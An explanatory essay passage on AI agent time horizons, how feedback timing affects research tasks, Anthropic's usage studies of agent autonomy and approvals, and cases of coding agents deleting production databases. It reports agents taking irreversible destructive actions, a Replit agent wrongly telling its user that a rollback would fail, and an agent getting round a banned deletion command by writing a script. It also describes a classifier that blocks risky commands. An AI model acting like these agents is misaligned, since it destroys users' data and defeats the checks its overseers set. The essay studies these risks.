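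For comparison, Naam predicted METR horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Among the models METR has tested, the 80% horizon doubles about every five points on the index. The predicted horizons are roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long as the horizons he found at those companies.

Most of this difference could arise because experts finish tasks faster than newcomers. METR's horizons are based on how long tasks take people who are new to a project, and on a handful of problems its contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the company's systems, a 16-minute task could take a newcomer between 80 minutes and almost five hours. The gap would then shrink from 33-fold to between two- and sevenfold. Naam knows about this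 effect but assumes it is at most tenfold.

Impossible requests also reduce an 80% horizon much more than a 50% one. Suppose one request in ten is too vague for anyone to complete, however short it is. To succeed on 80% of all requests, the agent must succeed on 89% of the possible ones. At a slope of 0.6, this cuts its 80% horizon by more than half but its 50% horizon by less than a quarter. If two requests in ten were impossible, the agent would have to succeed on all the others to reach 80%. Naam's adjustment deals with this problem in principle, and he says the remaining uncertainty doesn't change his conclusions much. But nobody has a reliable count of impossible requests, and METR's tasks include none by design.

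Naam also argues that the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's chart would predict. At first sight this is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own figures, since success doubled in one band and nearly tripled in the other. The conflict mostly disappears if we fit METR's formula to the two bands, taking 2.8 hours and 5.7 hours as their typical lengths:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
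|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months. The 80% horizon hardly grew because the curve became flatter, the effect Kwa described.

This calculation fits two numbers to two success rates, so it has no extra data to offset an error in either rate. If agents had succeeded on 32% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 28 minutes. At 38% it would be seven minutes, so better performance on long tasks would make the agents appear less reliable on short ones. The 50% horizon would stay between 121 and 141 minutes, because it is close to the length of the tasks that OpenAI measured. Estimating the 80% horizon requires good data on tasks of a few minutes, where a few vague requests or broken tools can make a large difference.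 The agreement with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck, because he made an adjustment that this calculation leaves out.

The growth within each band could come from a change in the tasks. According to iXBT, OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they delegate as the models improved. The figures overstate the progress if researchers learned to delegate the work that agents do well, and understate it if they began to delegate harder work.

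A change in the mix of tasks probably can't account for all of the growth. Inference code had the lowest published success rate of any specific kind of work, at 25%. The recent agents should therefore have completed about 25% of March's two-to-four-hour tasks even if all of them had been inference code, but March's agents completed 23% of a mixture of kinds. This argument is only suggestive, because the rates by kind may include tasks of other lengths, and some tasks within each kind are harder than others.

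Naam is therefore right that a long METR horizon doesn't mean an agent can reliably do hours of a researcher's ordinary work. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI also finds its models do worse on tasks from employees than on METR's original suite. Naam's case for slow growth is weaker. The 50% time horizon seems to be doubling somewhat more slowly on OpenAI's tasks than on METR's, about every five months compared with every 3.6, but both figures are rough and that could explain the difference.

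The success rate that matters depends on how much trouble a failure causes. A researcher who can see in a minute that an agent's program doesn't run may accept a 50% chance of success on two hours of work. If she needs an hour to find a hidden mistake, she may prefer to do the work herself. TechRadar reports that at OpenAI, work that agents appear to have finished can still need substantial correction.

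### When the result arrives

A fast test lets the agent correct a wrong decision before building on it. Suppose a research project takes a person five working days and requires one correct decision a day, and an agent makes each decision correctly 80% of the time.

In one version of the project, the agent runs a test every evening. The test catches 90% of wrong decisions and never rejects a right one. If the test fails, the agent does the day's work again and makes a fresh decision. When it moves on to the next day, the chance that its decision was right is

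0.8/(0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1) = 97.6%.

It gets all five right 88% of the time (0.976⁵), and the project takes it an average of 6.1 days at human speed.

In the other version, the only test is a three-week training run at the end. The agent gets all five decisions right 33% of the time (0.8⁵). A bad result doesn't show which of the five was wrong, and the agent has to wait at least another three weeks for the next result. The human time is still five days, because waiting doesn't count as working time.

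Early feedback also shrinks the success gap at each decision. With evening tests, a wrong choice on the first day lowers the chance of success only from 91% to 80%, because the agent will probably get to choose again. Without them, the chance falls from 41% to zero. With a threshold of 20 percentage points, none of the five decisions would count as consequential with evening tests, and all five would without them.

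This depends on the agent choosing differently after a failed test. If it makes the same mistake every time, the test only stops it from continuing with bad work. The test must also detect the relevant kind of mistake, which a row count would not do in the hypothetical database job.

METR's typical long task resembles the version with evening tests. METR describes it as repeatedly debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. Such a task can have great depth in Huang and colleagues' sense, because each result determines what to try next. But most of the decisions are repairable, since the next run of the program shows whether the fix worked. An agent can make many mistakes in a week of this work and still finish it by correcting them.

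Designing an evaluation is closer to the version with one late result. The designer has to decide what to measure, which tasks represent it and how to score them. A test can show that the scoring program runs, but the designer may not learn whether the evaluation measures anything useful until several models have taken it. METR's staff could speed this up by criticising early drafts, but that would take some of their own time.

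Researchers could measure the effect of feedback by giving agents the same tasks with and without access to the tests. They would also have to time people under both conditions, because people work more slowly when they can't check their results. If agents' success fell more than we would expect from the longer human times, the extra drop would show how much agents depend on feedback in ways that human working time doesn't capture.

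For now, the evidence on the slowest decisions in research comes mainly from the people who make them. According to iXBT, OpenAI's researchers still think they are better than agents at choosing promising directions and at judging code, data and scientific writing. They credit people with most of the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, although some pre-training specialists developed ideas together with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said Codex had suggested important ones. These researchers have an interest in believing they are better than agents, and one doubted that the advantage would last long.

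Slow decisions also limit how much fast agents speed up a whole project. METR examined Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that staff said in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, while METR estimated that the company's models were improving only about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. It also warned that its own figure relies on easily checked tasks and may overstate the improvement. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful from the public report. Both figures could still be right. If half of a project's time goes to waiting for results and deciding what to do next, doing the other half 12 times as fast makes the whole project only 1.8 times as fast.

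## Agents in use: unattended running time, approvals and irreversible actions

OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to give an agent. Anyone who uses an agent must also decide how long it may work before a person checks on it and what it may do without approval. METR's tests don't cover these decisions, because nobody intervenes during a run and very few tasks penalize mistakes. Records of agents in everyday use show what people decide.

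### Forty-five seconds and 45 minutes

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) draws on two sets of records. One is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. Anthropic can't link these calls into whole runs, so it had Claude judge each one separately, using the instructions and conversation that led up to it. Claude rated the action's risk and the agent's independence, each from 1 to 10, and judged whether a person was involved and whether anyone could reverse the action.

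The other set comes from Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow whole sessions. Anthropic measured how long Claude works before it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. It calls this unattended stretch a turn, though a turn can contain many agent steps.

Most unattended stretches are short. The median was about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat.

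Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* reports a similar pattern in a private dataset, where the median Claude Code session lasted one minute and one in a thousand lasted more than 94 minutes. But a session can contain several stretches of unattended running, so the 94-minute figure doesn't mean agents ran alone for twice as long as Anthropic found.

### Running time and time horizons

The longest stretches of unattended running grew about 1.8-fold in roughly 100 days. Over the same period, METR's time horizons would grow 1.7-fold at their rate since 2023 (doubling every 131 days) and 1.4-fold at their long-run rate (doubling every 196 days). So in late 2025 running time and time horizons grew at similar rates.

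The longest unattended stretches became shorter after mid-January, but Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had more than twice the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5. The median stretch stayed at about 45 seconds throughout.

An agent's unattended running time need not rise with the length of the tasks it can do, because a faster agent spends less time on the same work. If the longest tasks an agent can do would take a person five hours, it might finish them in 30 minutes. A successor that can do ten-hour tasks and works twice as fast would also finish its longest tasks in 30 minutes. Anthropic offers a version of Opus 4.6 that produces output 2.5 times as fast as the normal one, which shortens runs without changing the model's capability. Splitting a task between several agents that work at once has the same effect.

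Running time also depends on who is using the agent and for what. Anthropic suggests two possible reasons for the decline, but has not tested either. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February, and new users tend to give Claude less freedom. People may also have switched from hobby projects to narrower work tasks after the holidays.

Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It compares Opus 4.5's horizon of nearly five hours with the longest unattended stretches, which last 42 minutes, but warns that the two figures are not directly comparable. The comparison is weak evidence because the horizon is measured in human working time, and METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people. An agent that works seven times as fast as a person does nearly five hours of human work in 42 minutes.

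Anthropic's better evidence is that the longest unattended stretches grew smoothly, without jumping when new models came out. This suggests that users were gradually giving Claude freedom that earlier models could already have used, though steady improvements to Claude Code could also have contributed.

### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, separate what an agent can do from what it is allowed to do. They treat an agent's autonomy as something its developer chooses, and distinguish five levels by the user's role. The same agent could do the hypothetical database job at any of them:

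| Level | User's role | In the database job |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The manager plans and directs the merge, and the agent helps when she asks |
| 2 | Collaborator | They share the work, and she can edit the plan or take over |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, but asks her which column the website uses |
| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone until it needs her consent to delete the old column |
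| 5 | Observer | She can read the log and switch the agent off, but nothing else |

A weak agent can have a lot of autonomy. One of Feng and colleagues' examples is an agent that can use only a calculator but runs in the background and does large numbers of sums without supervision.

Feng and colleagues propose measuring autonomy by how much help an agent needs. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If its success rate is too low, it tries again with a user who only approves or rejects actions, then with one who also gives advice, and so on until it reaches the required rate. This would supplement OpenAI's figures for research tasks completed without intervention by showing how much help the failed tasks needed. But a more capable agent needs less help, so the procedure partly measures capability, which Feng and colleagues wanted to keep separate from autonomy.

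Users also set the level of autonomy. At the time of Anthropic's February study, Claude Code asked for approval before each action unless the user changed the settings. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of stretches of work, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

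Anthropic attributes this to a change in how people supervise. New users check each action beforehand, while experienced users watch and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Claude also limits its own autonomy by stopping to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it.

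Approving every action may give people less control than it seems to. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of action requests but rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them. A quarter of interactive sessions started with approval requests switched off. Anthropic also paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, which only 13.6% rejected. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

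The testers were working on practice projects and had little to lose, so the owner of a real database would probably check requests more carefully. The low stakes don't explain why the testers became less careful as the number of requests grew.

In August 2026 Anthropic made automatic approval the default on most of its individual and team plans. A separate classifier now checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's own test, but Anthropic sells the product, so independent tests would be useful. A new default can suddenly raise the share of sessions that run without human approval, even if the model stays the same.

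An agent may also make many of the decisions when a person is present. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed them to Claude or the user. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it.

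This is an unusual attempt to count decisions in real work, but the classifier did not test whether a different choice would have changed the outcome. Choosing which address column to trust might count only as a detail of execution.

### Half as many interventions

Kwa argues in his January note for METR that doubling an agent's time horizon does not double the degree of automation, partly because the remaining failures probably take more work to fix. Suppose an agent needs a person's help four times during a task, for 15 minutes each time. An agent with twice the horizon might need help only twice, but if each problem takes 30 minutes to understand and repair, the person still spends an hour on the task.

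Interventions by Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic doesn't report how long each intervention took, so these figures don't show whether staff spent less time supervising. If the average intervention took 64% longer in December, supervision time per session stayed the same. Kwa says researchers would need to record how long people spend writing prompts, waiting, checking results and coding by hand before they could convert a time horizon into time saved.

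The effect of doubling an agent's time horizon depends on how long the jobs are and how reliable the agent has to be. If jobs require a 98% success rate, then with METR's typical slope of 0.6, an agent with Opus 4.5's original 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes reaches that rate only on tasks of up to about three minutes. Doubling the horizon raises this to about six minutes. A company whose jobs all take five minutes could go from delegating none of them to delegating all of them, while a company whose jobs all take half an hour still couldn't delegate any.

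These short limits are very uncertain. Kwa estimates that METR would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length to measure a 99% horizon.

### Two four-hour tasks

The harm a failure does matters as well as its probability. Suppose an agent completes each of two four-hour tasks 90% of the time. In one, it reorganises a copy of some files, so the owner can always start again. In the other, it must also send a quotation to a customer, pay a supplier and delete old records. Nobody can undo these three actions, and the agent has a 1% chance of getting each one wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%.

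The expected loss from these actions is

expected loss = p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + p₃c₃,

where p is the probability of an error and c is its cost. If a wrong quotation costs $500, a wrong payment $5,000 and a wrong deletion $200,000, the expected loss is $5 + $50 + $2,000 = $2,055. The errors don't have to be independent for this sum to hold, as long as the costs add up.

If an ordinary failure costs $400 in extra work, such failures add $40 to the expected loss on each task. Assuming a slope of 0.6, doubling the agent's horizon would raise its success rate on both tasks from 90% to about 94% and reduce the $40 to $23. The $2,055 would stay the same unless the agent also made fewer mistakes in the three irreversible actions.

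The two tasks have the same human time and the same success rate, so those figures alone give no reason to supervise one more closely. The tasks differ in how many irreversible actions they involve, but the size of the potential losses also matters. In the second task, the deletion alone accounts for more than 95% of the total expected loss.

In Anthropic's sample, Claude judged 0.8% of tool calls, or roughly 8,000, to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The percentage depends partly on how an agent divides its work into calls. An agent that makes a hundred small edits before sending one email has a much lower share of irreversible calls than one that makes all the edits in a single call.

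Anthropic also estimates that a person was involved in some way in 73% of tool calls, but it treats this as an upper limit because Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Some of the riskiest actions were probably tests, which Anthropic often can't distinguish from real use.

### How Claude Code deleted a course website

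In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Alexey Grigorev describes a mistake that looked irreversible. He runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free courses on data and machine learning. On 26 February 2026 he was using Claude Code to move a second website to AWS, Amazon's cloud service. He managed both sites with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes servers, databases and networks. Terraform keeps a "state file" that lists everything it manages.

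Claude advised Grigorev to keep the new site separate from the course website, but he refused because sharing the existing network would save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. According to *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Rootly's interview with him, he had also switched off the approval requests.

Grigorev's state file was still on his old computer, so Terraform had no record of any existing resources. It planned to create about a hundred instead of the expected five or six. Grigorev stopped it partway through and told Claude to delete only the duplicates, leaving the live site alone.

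While Claude was deleting the duplicates, Grigorev copied the Terraform folder from his old computer and told Claude about it. Claude unpacked the folder, and the old state file replaced the new one without Grigorev noticing. Claude then suggested running "terraform destroy", which deletes everything listed in the current state file, because this would be simpler than removing the duplicates one by one. Grigorev thought this made sense and let Claude run the command.

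The command deleted the course website's database, network and servers. The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and other submissions. AWS also deleted the automatic backups, which Grigorev had not expected.

The whole episode took about an hour, and nobody measured how long the work would take a skilled person. The work was routine for Grigorev, who teaches Terraform. A single command caused the deletion, but it became dangerous only when the state file changed. Before that, it would have targeted the duplicates. Fortune (2026) attributes the deletion to a small mistake in setting up the new laptop, but the missing file alone would not have caused it. The danger came from restoring the file during the cleanup. As in the hypothetical database job, the outcome depended on which record the agent relied on.

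Grigorev paid for a better support plan, which added about 10% to his AWS bill. AWS staff then found a backup that he couldn't see from his own account, and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table alone contained 1,943,200 rows. He writes that without that backup, the data from older courses would have been permanently lost.

Other deletions have turned out to be less permanent than they first seemed. In July 2025 an agent from the software company Replit deleted a production database and told its user that a rollback wouldn't work, but he recovered the data himself (Fortune, 2025). In April 2026 an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that a single request erased both the database and its backups, leading to a 30-hour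 outage. The cloud provider later recovered the data and extended its policy of delaying deletions by 48 hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*.

The three recoveries show why it is hard to judge from an agent's transcript whether an action is irreversible, because this can depend on a backup that neither the agent nor its user knows about. We can't infer from three cases how often people get their data back. Delaying deletion also lowers the expected loss by limiting the damage from mistakes, but it doesn't make the agent more reliable.

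### More work and more chances for damage

Time horizons still matter for autonomy. An agent that fails most two-hour tasks is not much use for unattended two-hour jobs, whatever permissions it has. Longer horizons let people delegate more, and Claude Code usage is consistent with this. Anthropic estimated what each task would cost on a freelance marketplace, and the average rose 27% between October 2025 and April 2026. Some of the change may come from users learning to delegate better. Experts set off about 12 actions with each instruction, compared with about five for novices.

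The work is also changing in a way that could increase the risk. Over the same months, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent deploying, configuring or running software rose from 14% to 21%. Grigorev was doing the second kind of work when he lost his database.

Longer runs also give an agent more chances to do something irreversible. If each action had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a run of ten actions would have an 8% chance of including one or more, and a run of 100 would have a 55% chance. In reality, the chance varies by task. An agent could make a thousand edits to a copy of a program without doing lasting harm, whereas if it sent ten emails, all ten actions would be irreversible.

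A better agent may also make fewer mistakes in irreversible actions. Suppose its runs contain twice as many of them, but it gets each one wrong half as often. The expected loss per run stays the same, and the loss for a given amount of work halves. If its error rate stays the same, the expected loss per run doubles. Neither Anthropic's usage studies nor time horizons measure this error rate, so we can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

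Grigorev told Rootly that he doesn't want to go back to working without agents because they save him a lot of time. After the deletion, he turned on deletion protection for the database and began storing backups outside Terraform. He still lets Claude prepare Terraform plans, but he checks every plan and runs the commands himself. He doesn't trust a list of forbidden commands because he had read about an agent that got around a ban on one deletion command by writing a Python script to do the same thing. He recommends that larger companies give agents no access to the live database.
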